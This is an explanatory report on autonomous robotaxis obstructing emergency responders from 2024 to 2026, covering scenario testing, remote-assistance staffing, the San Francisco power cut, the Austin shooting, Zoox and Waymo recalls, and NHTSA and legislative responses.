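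*OVPD* (2026), which comes from a driving challenge that combines real and virtual testing, includes the closest match to the Polk and Turk collision. In that test, an AV turning left at a T-junction meets an ambulance that runs a red light from behind an obstruction. Another test puts unannounced roadworks in the car's path. Both can show whether a car avoids a crash, but neither description includes a crew that has taken over a street.

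A more basic limit is that the clips last only nine to about twenty seconds, far less than a fire scene. A clip that short can test whether a car detects the first hose, but not whether it can get out after the street behind it is blocked.

### Generated scenes and closed courses

Developers can generate video to get more examples than the logs contain. They train a neural network on recordings until it produces new camera views that look like real driving. A network that also responds to the car's actions, so that braking changes the views that follow, is called a learned world model.

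*OpenLongTail* (2026) uses generated views from several cameras to add rare situations to a driving model's training data. The researchers tested models in a simulator where each action affected what happened next. In work zones, two of the trained versions had no collisions and scored 0.958 and 0.950. At complex intersections, both collided in 12.5 percent of runs and scored about 0.7. The other two categories the paper highlights are cyclists and uncommon vehicles, so the results do not establish how the models would behave at a fire.

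Generated scenes may inherit the gaps in their training data. A network trained on few examples of charged hoses may draw them badly, or make them vanish when a truck passes in front. It could also produce a convincing officer whose gesture has no clear meaning. Even if the video is perfect, someone must still specify what the car should have done. Generation could help greatly by adding smoke, darkness and variety, provided firefighters check a sample for realism.

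Real people can react to the car on a closed course, a private test site without public traffic. Waymo says it developed features through closed-course testing and research with emergency officials in San Francisco and Phoenix. TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, took part in tests that Waymo says confirmed its cars could recognise officers' instructions and handle active accident scenes.

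This is better evidence than a simulation of the same gestures, but Waymo did not report how many layouts were tested, how often the cars succeeded or whether any test included a charged hose. TÜV SÜD was checking Waymo's first responder program against industry guidelines, which is broader and less demanding than checking whether the cars can handle most scenes. A course also takes time to reset, so crews could try perhaps dozens of layouts, while a simulator could try thousands.

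### Evidence that a library covers emergency scenes

The number of scenarios in a library is a poor measure of its coverage, because a library could contain a million variations of a parked fire engine and no fire hoses. A more useful test is to freeze the library, collect the next 60 emergency scenes that cars or responders report, and count how many it already represents. If it represents all 60 and they are a fair sample, it probably lacks fewer than 5 percent of such scenes. An independent group should define in advance what counts as a match, because a loose definition would make almost any library look complete.

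Developers can also estimate how likely a fleet is to encounter a new type of scene. Suppose a fleet has encountered 400 emergency scenes, and 80 of them are of types that occurred only once. A standard statistical estimate of the chance that the next scene is of a new type is 80 divided by 400, or 20 percent. This figure should fall as the library improves, and a jump after a launch in a new city would be a warning. Developers should collect scenes from fire and police reports as well as the cars' logs, because the software may not have detected the scenes it handled worst.

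To cover a scene, a developer must also simulate it accurately enough to predict what the car will do. A developer could test this by running the same 30 layouts in simulation and on a closed course with a real crew free to react, then publishing both sets of results, including how long the car blocked the crew and whether it left when told to. If the cars did much worse with the real crew than in simulation, the library would be missing something even if it contained every layout. No AV company appears to have published such a comparison for emergency scenes.

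## Stopped robotaxis and the people who move them, 2024 to 2026

In August 2025 a fire near Redwood City, California, held up traffic on Interstate 280. A Waymo robotaxi with a passenger inside got stuck trying to get round the stopped cars, and the company's remote staff could not free it. Waymo called 911, and its employee wanted the officers at the scene to drive the car away and find the passenger another ride, according to TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*. The California Highway Patrol drove the robotaxi to a car park about 30 minutes after the call, according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), an Italian account.

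TechCrunch found at least six cases in which first responders took control of a Waymo and moved it out of traffic during an emergency. In San Francisco in 2023, fire crews mostly had to wait for Cruise or Waymo to move a car. On Interstate 280, Waymo asked the police to move the car.

### Four ways to move a stopped car

When a Waymo cannot determine how to continue, it sends a request to remote assistance and waits in place until an agent responds. Delay can start before the request, because the software first has to detect that the car is stuck. A car that has stopped for a siren, or that treats a fire engine as ordinary stopped traffic, may not send a request. Once sent, a request may wait in a queue, and the agent needs time to understand the scene.

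Remote agents can also make mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the staff of Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Every company told Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice, but the Waymo's software followed it in this case.

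According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only Waymo's US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and safety incidents, can move a stopped car. If remote advice fails, a blocked ambulance may have to wait while one team hands the problem to another. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can take over and drive at up to 10 mph. At that speed, a car covers 20 metres in about five seconds after a remote worker takes control.

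A firefighter or police officer can call a robotaxi company's hotline about a stopped car or talk to the company's staff through the car itself. Responders who talk through the car don't have to look up a number or explain which of several identical white cars is in the way. Either way, an employee has to answer, understand the problem and reach a colleague who can act on it.

Waymo tells passengers on its help page that it will send its roadside assistance team if necessary, and it also uses local towing firms. Most of the delay is travel time. A van averaging 12 mph takes 15 minutes to cover three miles, and a fire or power cut slows traffic further. Some stops take little skill to fix. Passengers sometimes leave a door open, and the operators pay nearby gig workers to close it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders*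 (2026).

**A responder drives the car.** Waymo lets responders switch off the automated driving and take the wheel. This is probably the fastest option when an officer is already beside the car and knows the procedure, but it takes the officer away from other work, and each company has its own procedure. Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief of a Phoenix suburb, told the Los Angeles Times that he wanted one standard approach so crews would not have to guess how to immobilise a car, open its doors or reach its remote staff.

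Tesla unveiled its Cybercab robotaxi in 2024 without a steering wheel or pedals. At many emergency scenes, the fastest way to move a stopped car is to get in and drive it, but a car with no manual controls has to be driven remotely, pushed or towed. Leh (2026) reported in *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches* that the city's crews had recently completed training on the Cybercab.

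### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Markey wrote to seven AV companies in February 2026 to ask about their remote staff. Waymo replied that about 70 agents were on duty at any given time, overseeing some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about 43 cars per agent. The agents work from four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines.

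One agent for every 43 cars could be generous or reckless staffing, depending on how often the cars request help. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often that happens, so outsiders know how many agents Waymo has but not how close they are to their limit on a normal day.

According to Markey's report, half of Waymo's remote assistance agents work overseas, and they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Messages take about 250 milliseconds to travel between a car and an overseas agent, compared with 150 milliseconds for an agent in the United States. The companies that gave figures reported average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds.

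A quarter-second delay could matter if an agent approves a move just as a firefighter steps out, but it is negligible compared with the minutes-long delays that responders complain about. An agent who has never learned American traffic rules might misread an officer's signals or a closed street, but nobody has published evidence that overseas agents clear blockages more slowly than American ones. Based on the public record, the number of available agents is the more serious concern.

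On 31 March 2026, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance. He accepted that human helpers might be an important backup for the software, and objected mainly to the lack of standards and disclosure.

### What TÜV SÜD examined

Waymo has answered responders' complaints mainly by training them. By its own count, it had trained 2,500 responders by August 2023, more than 15,000 from over 75 agencies by December 2024, and more than 30,000 by March 2026. In December 2025 the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, launched a free online course with the company. Its three modules cover how the cars respond to police and emergency operations, how to approach and interact with a car, and how to free passengers or disconnect the battery (GHSA, 2025). Anyone who passes a quiz can download a certificate.

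In December 2024 Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD had assessed its First Responder Program, which includes a written guide dating from 2018, training, and contact with emergency agencies. TÜV SÜD checked the programme against AVSC-I-01-2024, SAE's best-practice guidelines, and found it consistent with industry standards.

That is evidence that Waymo had sensible procedures, and the closed-course tests that TÜV SÜD joined suggest its cars could follow an officer's instructions on a test site. But the announcement doesn't establish how well the procedures work in practice, because it includes no measurements from public streets, such as how long responders wait for someone to answer the hotline or how often and for how long cars block ambulances.

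Training has a similar limit. It should help an officer who needs to drive the vehicle, and it tells crews whom to call, but it doesn't shorten their time on hold. A year after the assessment, San Francisco experienced long hold times.

### The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote assistance to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) set out what happened next in a filing to the state commission on 30 January:

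- From noon, the first signals failed. The cars coped without notable trouble for several hours.
- At about 3 p.m., Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power.
- At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above normal. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars sat at dark intersections until they did.
- At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended rides and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them in.

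The company therefore kept taking passengers for almost an hour after the surge began. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

City officials presented their side on 2 March 2026, at a hearing of a committee of the Board of Supervisors, San Francisco's legislature. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, published a summary. The two accounts measure different things:

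| | Waymo | SFCTA |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the problem | 829 cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more | Over 1,500 robotaxis stalled |
| Cars that people had to retrieve | Under 4 percent of the stops | At least 63 |
| Cars that responders moved | Two that it knew of | At least two |
| Effect on emergency services | Declined to speculate about responders' experience | One ambulance delayed for 40 minutes; firefighters blocked on the way to two fires |

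The transportation authority's figure of 1,500 robotaxis appears to be a count of stops rather than cars, since only 829 cars operated in the area between noon and 11 p.m. and each could stop more than once. The retrieval figures are consistent with each other, since 63 is 3.95 percent of 1,593.

The commission defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo objected that its total of 1,593 may include cars waiting in ordinary congestion, and that nobody can be certain help was needed without reviewing each stop by hand. Even so, that many stops of at least two minutes add up to at least 53 hours of stationary cars, and the true total could be much higher. The commission had asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo gave no durations, and its representatives declined again at the March hearing.

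The threshold also leaves out stops that matter to responders. A car that holds up an ambulance for 90 seconds and then drives off does not count as a stoppage event.

The 40-minute ambulance delay is the most serious harm reported from the power cut, and far longer than the 90 seconds in dispute in the Cruise case of August 2023. The summary attributes the delay to a Waymo but does not explain how one car could hold an ambulance for that long, and the streets were already congested. It also gives no information about the patient or whether another ambulance arrived first. Waymos also kept firefighters from reaching two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

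Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency management department, testified that one of her staff spent nearly an hour on hold with Waymo, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. She said police had to help clear Waymos from at least four intersections by calling the company, calling a tow truck or moving the cars themselves. Waymo apologised at the hearing and said the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed its answers on the responders' hotline.

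### Why one cause can overwhelm the staff

When a power cut makes hundreds of robotaxis request remote assistance at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. A company can staff its remote assistance for a normal day because cars usually get into trouble for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked van in Phoenix or a removal lorry in Los Angeles. Those requests arrive at scattered times, so a modest team can keep up.

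As a rough illustration using Waymo's staffing figures, suppose each request takes an agent 30 seconds, so 70 agents can answer 140 requests a minute. If each of 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour, about 50 requests arrive in an average minute. Random variation might raise that to 70 in a busy minute, but that is half of what the agents can handle, so almost every car would get an immediate answer.

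If 800 of the cars were in a blackout and each needed help after every four minutes of driving, they would send 200 requests a minute if they never had to wait, and the other 2,200 cars would send about 37 more. The staff could still answer only 140 a minute, so a queue would build until enough cars were waiting to slow new requests to that rate. Each car in the blackout would then drive for four minutes and stop for about three and a half, leaving nearly half of the 800 stationary at any moment. If agents answered requests in order, a car in Phoenix that needed help for an unrelated reason would also wait about three and a half minutes.

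The request rates and the 30 seconds per request are invented, the staffing figures date from two months after the power cut, and Waymo's 829 cars were not necessarily all in the area at once. The real queue may have been shorter or longer. But the example shows how a team with plenty of spare capacity at four o'clock can be far behind by half past five. Answering all 237 requests a minute would take 119 agents, 49 more than Waymo has on duty. Alternatively, halving the requests from the blackout would reduce the total to 137 a minute, which the existing staff could just handle.

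Waymo has mostly chosen to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests about dead signals. An internal alert also goes off when such requests suddenly increase, so the company can act sooner. These are sensible fixes for another power cut, but they would help less after an earthquake that drops bricks into hundreds of streets, because each blocked street might prompt a separate request. Waymo also told the city that it had given its hotline dispatchers more training and introduced a way to rank problems by urgency, but it would not say when it would have more capacity.

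A power cut that strands robotaxis can also hinder the people who would get them moving. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals. A car without a connection cannot get an answer from a remote agent, even if one is free. Several companies told Markey that their cars often respond to a lost or slow connection by entering a minimal risk condition, typically at the side of the road. In its filing, Waymo blamed the volume of requests and did not mention lost connections, so it is unclear how many cars stopped because they lost their connection. The power cut also disrupted Waymo's depots and kept the city's responders busy.

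Fortune (2025) quoted a warning that an earthquake would leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the road. That number seems too high for San Francisco at the time, since Waymo had about 3,000 cars nationwide a few months later. Several hundred is realistic, and an earthquake would also leave the city with fewer officers free to move them.

### The Austin shooting and other blockages in Texas

At about 2 a.m. on 1 March 2026, the day before the San Francisco hearing, a gunman attacked a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin, Texas. Three people died and more than a dozen were injured. A Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger nearby stopped across the street in front of an ambulance.

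A bystander's video shows the robotaxi inching forward as a police cruiser pulls up behind it, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). An officer gets out and talks to Waymo through the car's speaker. After at least a minute, the car drives off into a parking garage. Waymo told CBS News that the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way. If so, it chose a manoeuvre in which a car that hesitates halfway through can block the road.

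Accounts differ on who moved the car. Police later said that an officer drove it away manually and that it took a few minutes, according to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026). CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* also describes the officer getting in and driving, but The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian* says the company moved the car at the officer's request. The Daily Dot also quotes the passenger who had ordered the car, who said it blocked emergency vehicles "for a couple of minutes". Futurism reported that the ambulance backed out and took another route.

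Captain Christa Stedman, the emergency medical service's spokesperson, told Axios that the car had briefly interfered with one ambulance and that the officer resolved it "without a significant impact to patient care". Robert Luckritz, who heads the service, told reporters he did not believe the blockage had affected any patient's outcome, because responders had reached the scene within 57 seconds.

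This is credible, and the service had no obvious reason to protect Waymo. But Luckritz's reason was that other responders were already there. A minute or two might have mattered if the blocked ambulance had been the first to arrive, or if the injured had outnumbered the crews on hand. The procedure also took at least a minute even though a police officer was standing next to the car and, by Stedman's account, followed it correctly.

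A deputy constable in Dallas had to drive an empty Waymo out of the way of emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building, according to DeLatte (2026), in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*. Body-camera video made public by June 2026 shows the deputy behind the wheel.

An Austin council committee met on 29 April to discuss the shooting. Waymo did not attend, but it said it had given officials a confidential account of the incident and would improve its emergency response procedures. On 14 September an empty Waymo and an Austin fire engine got into a slow standoff as the engine tried to turn into a hotel driveway. A hotel guest filmed it, according to a short notice on AutoSpies, a car news site. The video shows that more than six months after the shooting, a Waymo in the same city could still fail to get out of an emergency vehicle's way,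 though one video is weak evidence about whether the new procedures work.

### Who should move them

At the San Francisco hearing, Carroll said that police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance" for Waymo and that this was not tenable. Sam Cooper, an incident response specialist at Waymo, pointed to the 1,000 responders in the city who had taken the company's online training. Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who had called the hearing, replied, "You kind of still expect our first responders to do roadside assistance," and complained that the company was only offering to train them better for it.

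Waymo says responders had asked for a way to take over a stopped car. A spokesperson said the company did not want these takeovers to become the default and tried to limit them, preferring to have the car drive itself out of the lane. Its representatives agreed at the hearing that the city's responders were doing too much of this work.

Nobody defends the arrangement in principle, and most of the disagreement is about the first few minutes. Manual takeover is a good safety provision, and removing it would make the delays worse. When an ambulance is waiting and an officer is two metres from the car, no roadside team can move it as quickly as the officer can, however well Waymo staffs the team. The city's complaint is stronger where there was time to send someone else. On Interstate 280 the car waited half an hour, and Waymo asked the police to drive it away despite having its own roadside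 team. During the power cut, Waymo could have suspended service at five o'clock and freed its agents to deal with the cars that already needed help.

First responders also handle calls about sleeping passengers. Austin recorded 99 of them in Waymo's first nine months there. A taxi driver would shake the passenger awake, but a remote agent can only talk through the speakers and look through the interior camera, and company rules often require a call to 911 if the passenger doesn't respond. When the agent can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. A commander in the city's medical service told the Los Angeles Times that only about 3 percent of these calls end with a trip to hospital.

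Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, argued in the same article that cities are "massively subsidizing" automated driving. He said a company loses much of its incentive to fix the problem when someone else takes on the responsibility. The argument is plausible, since Waymo pays nothing for an officer's time but would have to pay for another roadside crew. But blocked ambulances bring hearings, federal attention and viral videos, which a company trying to enter new cities has good reason to avoid. Charging operators for each car a responder has to move would give them a more direct incentive, though a company might then hesitate to ask for help when it needs it.

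Emergency officials took their complaints to NHTSA in March 2026, at a meeting that WIRED reported on 29 April. Officials in Austin and San Francisco believed that Waymo's behaviour around emergencies had begun to improve and then got worse, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*. Their impression deserves weight because they deal with the cars every week, but a growing fleet would cause more blockages even if each car behaved as before, and crews would understandably see that as a decline. Waymo could help to distinguish worse behaviour from fleet growth by publishing how often responders have had to move its cars, but Blasting News reported that the company had refused to give a number.

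## Robotaxis entering active scenes and the regulators' response, 2025 to 2026

In December 2025 a Waymo drove through a police standoff in Los Angeles while officers held a suspect at gunpoint. Police1, a news site for police officers, mentions the incident in one sentence of its article *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. A Good Morning America headline from about that time describes a Waymo taking a passenger into an apparent police standoff, probably the same one.

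The car did not treat the officers with their guns drawn as a warning to stay away. Neither account mentions cones or tape, which police seldom have time to put out when they have just stopped someone. Most human drivers would turn away at the sight of a drawn gun. Software can correctly label the officers as pedestrians and their cars as stopped vehicles without recognizing the reason to keep out of the street.

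Two months later, a Waymo entered an active police response on Cheshire Bridge Road in Atlanta, according to Hoodline's *Atlanta cops get six page playbook for reining in Waymo robotaxis* (2026). The Machine Herald (2026), a publisher of machine-written summaries, drew on TechCrunch to describe what seems to be the same incident. It calls the location a crime scene and adds that a first responder had to disengage the car.

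Atlanta's police already had written instructions for dealing with Waymos, in a special order in force since 20 May 2025. According to the order, the cars are designed to pull over when they detect flashing emergency lights, then unlock their doors and lower their windows so that a Waymo employee can talk to the officer. Pulling over is right when a police car is behind the robotaxi, but when police cars are parked ahead with their lights flashing, the robotaxi should turn onto another road before reaching them. The car in Atlanta probably missed or misread the lights, though neither account describes how police had marked the scene.

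### Zoox and the smoke in Las Vegas

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a similar failure at a fire on 20 June 2026, and its recall filing explains more than the public accounts of the Waymo incidents. Quartz (2026) places the fire in Las Vegas. According to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), heavy smoke hid the scene and responders had not yet put out cones. The empty robotaxi drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It reversed with guidance from a remote employee, and the responders then set out cones, closing two of the three through lanes.

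Quartz wrote that the employee took remote control of the car. The filing mentions only guidance, so the software may have reversed the car itself.

According to the filing, the software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke in certain situations, particularly at active emergency scenes. All 105 of Zoox's cars had the defect because they ran software the company had released since 23 April. Zoox said the defect could lead to a crash in poor visibility or obstruct responders. It found no injuries and no other similar events. However, a fleet of 105 cars encounters few large fires, so a single event is weak evidence that the failure was rare.

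An AV can treat smoke as a sign of fire and take another street, even when no fire engine is visible. Smoke also reduces how far the car can see, so the car should slow down whatever is causing the smoke. A car doing 35 mph needs about 25 metres to stop, even if it reacts quickly and brakes hard. If it can see only 10 metres ahead, it has to slow to about 20 mph to be able to stop within that distance. The hard braking in Las Vegas would fit a car that entered the smoke too fast, but Zoox published no speeds or distances.

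Zoox left the form's space for the cause of the defect blank, although its chronology says that it investigated the root cause from 22 June to 8 July. The software may have filtered out the smoke. Smoke scatters laser pulses, so a lidar may detect it as a cloud of points just ahead of the car. Exhaust fumes and steam from a manhole have the same effect, so the software has to ignore some of these clouds, and it could wrongly ignore heavy smoke from a fire. Alternatively, the car may have recognised the smoke correctly but had no adequate rule for responding to it.

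In the first version of its filing, which NHTSA dates 8 July, Zoox promised new software and said that, as an interim step, it had strengthened its "existing measures" for keeping cars away from active fires. On 15 July, 25 days after the incident, the company released the new software to all its cars on public roads. It described the update as an improvement to an existing ability to detect and respond to smoke, and gave no test results.

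### NHTSA's letter of 8 July 2026

On the day Zoox filed, Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wrote to driverless vehicle developers, alleging a "clear pattern" of interference over the previous several months. He said AVs had driven straight into active scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to basic cues such as flares and smoke. He called this unacceptable, noted that human drivers who impede responders can be fined or even jailed, and promised meetings with developers by the end of the month.

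The letter doesn't name a company or give dates or the number of incidents, so nobody outside the agency can check how strong the pattern is. However, publicly reported incidents include examples of all three kinds of failure. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* treated Waymo as the target, and Waymo declined to comment.

Zoox's safety committee decided on the recall on 7 July, a day before the letter, so the recall was not a reply to it. But Zoox had told NHTSA about the fire on 25 June, as a federal exemption programme required, and the two had been discussing it since. Those discussions may have influenced both the recall and the letter.

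Morrison called the inability to detect and respond to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", the ISO 21448 term for a design flaw rather than a broken part. The wording matters because NHTSA can force a recall over how an AV behaves around a fire engine only by treating that behaviour as a defect. Manufacturers must recall vehicles that break a federal safety standard or have a safety-related defect, and no federal standard yet covers such behaviour.

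The term "functional insufficiency" places the fault in the design, which counters a developer's possible defence that nothing was defective because the sensors worked and the software did what its engineers had designed it to do. Morrison's refusal to treat emergency scenes as edge cases is aimed at a second possible defence, that the car behaved badly but the situation was too rare to pose an unreasonable risk.

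The first defence was already weak, because federal law counts a defect in performance as a defect and companies had been recalling software that wasn't good enough. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes Waymo's 2025 recall of 1,212 cars whose software sometimes failed to detect chains and gates. The cars had been in at least seven low-speed crashes. Waymo had fixed all the cars months before the recall, but the law requires a company to report a safety defect even after repairing it.

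The letter is better read as a warning than as a new legal rule. Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, a client alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that the letter is not binding and sets no performance standard. It is also not a finding of defect. If NHTSA ordered a recall and the company fought it, the agency would need evidence about particular cars, which a term borrowed from an engineering standard would not provide. Axios reported in July that NHTSA had not opened a safety investigation into the problem, although it often does so for similar concerns.

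### After the letter

Neither NHTSA nor any developer appears to have published what the companies proposed at the July meetings, so it is unclear whether any of them promised changes such as a faster hotline or new software. The public record covers only what NHTSA and the companies did afterwards.

On 30 July NHTSA announced measures meant mostly to speed up deployment. One was an exemption allowing Zoox to put up to 2,500 robotaxis a year into commercial service for two years, granted three weeks after the company had recalled its whole fleet of 105. The exemption covers equipment rules written for cars with drivers, such as those on windscreen wipers and mirrors, and comes with a condition that gives the agency some control over how the cars operate. According to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), NHTSA can issue operating authorisations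 to Zoox and widen them as the technology matures. It could use them to demand better behaviour at fires before allowing the fleet to grow.

The same package opened a public docket for new federal guidance, including on how AVs interact with emergency responders. NHTSA called the guidance the first major one for AV developers since 2017 in *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the press release that accompanied the July letter. The agency also put $5 million into a three-year partnership to gather data for a national performance standard. Morrison told Reuters that NHTSA would use its enforcement powers if the interference continued, according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026).

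Progress on the rules has been slow compared with the urgency of the letter. The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) reported that the status of the guidance was still on the agenda for a workshop on 1 and 2 December. Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reported that NHTSA aimed to finish its competency standards before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. In October the agency proposed a standard for optional cyan lamps that would identify a car as automated, which it said would help police and other responders. The lamps would not improve a robotaxi's ability to recognise police officers.

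### The officer the car could no longer see

On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E087000, which concerns intersections where officers direct traffic by hand. The recall is Waymo's clearest admission about emergency scenes and covers 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet.

According to AutoSpies' (2026) summary of the filing, an officer signalled a Waymo to stop at an intersection on 8 May, and it stopped. Cross traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, also says that the car had followed the officer's directions before something obstructed its view.

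The crash probably happened in Austin. A federal crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) describes a collision there with the same features, on an unspecified day in May 2026. The Waymo was heading west and stopped at an intersection where police were directing traffic. It waited for cross traffic to clear, then moved off at the same intersection into which an officer had directed a southbound car. The two cars hit each other at their front corners, with the Waymo travelling at 8 mph. Nobody reported an injury, but both cars needed a tow. Waymo stated that the car was within its operational design domain, so the company regarded an intersection run by police as somewhere its software was meant to drive.

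That crash report does not mention an officer telling the Waymo to stop, so without the recall, the collision would look like an ordinary misjudgement about when to go.

The car must have recognized the officer's signal, because it stopped, but it didn't retain the order. Software can obey a red light without memory, because the light stays red for as long as drivers have to wait and the software checks it many times a second. An officer, however, raises a hand for a moment and then turns to deal with another line of cars, so the stopped drivers have to remember the order until the officer waves them on.

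A car could proceed against an officer's stop signal without any sensor error if its planning software worked only from what the sensors currently detect. While the officer is in view, the software's list of objects includes a person signalling "stop", and the car waits. When a truck passes between them, the person and the signal disappear from the list. The planner then has an apparently empty intersection and no instruction to wait, so the car goes. This is a simplified illustration, because Waymo has not published its planner's design, but it matches the sequence in the filing.

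The obstruction contributed to the crash by hiding the other vehicle, but a car that had retained the instruction would have stayed where it was while that vehicle drove past.

Tracking software often keeps an object on its list briefly after losing sight of it, which helps when a pedestrian walks behind a van. In this case, the car's software needed to store the officer's order to wait as well as track the officer. One remedy is to store "wait" as a separate state that ends only after a specific event, such as a new signal from the officer.

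Deciding what else should end an officer's instruction is harder. The officer may walk away when the traffic light starts working again, or a second officer may wave the car through. The car might also miss a signal from an officer hidden behind a bus. If the car drops the instruction too soon, it repeats the May crash, and if it waits for a signal that never comes, it becomes another stopped robotaxi that someone has to move. It could contact remote assistance if an agent is free. Neither AutoSpies nor The Straits Times explains how Waymo's update determines that an instruction has expired.

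A test will miss this fault if the simulated officer stays in full view or if the test ends with a pass as soon as the car stops. To expose it, the test has to hide the officer after the car has obeyed, keep running for several more seconds, and send another car through.

Waymo's cars had also driven on too early at school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymos that stopped or were stopping for a bus, then proceeded while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The sequence looks similar, but the signals were still visible, so it seems less likely that the software had lost track of them. According to the report, Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up buses, a goal that could conflict with waiting for one.

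The school-bus recall is also a reason for caution about the new fix. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the school-bus update had worked, and The Straits Times reported that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. Waymo began sending out the hand-signal update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. It has published no results showing how often the updated cars obey an officer they can no longer see. AutoSpies reports that the hand-signal recall came so late partly because Waymo and NHTSA had been discussing how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. Those discussions are the closest thing to a known result of NHTSA's pressure, whether or not they took place at the July meetings.

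Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that a company spokesperson called the recall, and another filed the same day, "standard steps" in refining the technology.

### The traffic break on Interstate 280

On the day Waymo finished installing that update, one of its cars tried to pass a line of police cars on Interstate 280 in the San Francisco Bay Area. California Highway Patrol officers were slowing northbound traffic while debris was cleared from the road. A video taken from another car shows the attempt and an officer steering a cruiser into the Waymo's path. The Highway Patrol confirmed to NBC Bay Area that several officers had used their vehicles to block the Waymo, and that it eventually stayed back with the other traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the car briefly drove on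 the shoulder.

The officers were running a traffic break, in which one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can overtake. This gives crews ahead a stretch of empty road without cones. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, remembered that his first traffic break after moving to California confused him, but he stayed behind the swerving police car because the officer obviously didn't want to be passed.

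The police car's weaving was the cue to stay behind it. A police car with its lights on at the roadside normally means that drivers should move over, slow down and pass. Planning software would also ordinarily treat a slow vehicle with space beside it as one to overtake. In a traffic break, following either rule would take the vehicle into the lane that police are trying to keep empty. The hand-signal update might not help, because it concerns people directing traffic at intersections.

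The following week the California DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways. The department said it did so because Waymos had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, though the traffic break added to the publicity. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. Its other November recall, 26E086000, covers closed freeway lanes and lists eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none involving a collision or injury. At the end of the month Waymo still had no software remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways.

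### Hotlines, geofence notices and penalties

California had already passed a law about several of these problems, Assembly Bill 1777, in 2024. From 1 July 2026, it requires AV operators to staff a telephone line for emergency officials and to direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's geofence message. Police can also issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company when a car breaks a traffic law. Before that, officers had nobody to cite when a car had no driver, and driverless cars had "gotten away with it", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (May 2026).

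Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced a federal version in the summer of 2026, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. His office presented it as building on NHTSA's letter, and San Francisco's mayor, fire chief and police chief supported it. Fischer's summary allows a comparison with the state law:

| Stage of an emergency | California law | Mullin's bill |
|---|---|---|
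| Before one happens | — | Operators send responders a guide and rescue sheet for each vehicle, and update them within five days of a material change |
| A responder calls the company | Staffed emergency line | Line open at all hours with a 30-second response standard, starting 90 days after enactment |
| Officials close an area | Cars directed out or away within two minutes | Compliance within two minutes; the notice can last up to 72 hours |
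| A company breaks the rules | Police notice to the company for a traffic violation | Federal civil penalties |
| Driving performance | — | NHTSA must set minimum standards within two years |

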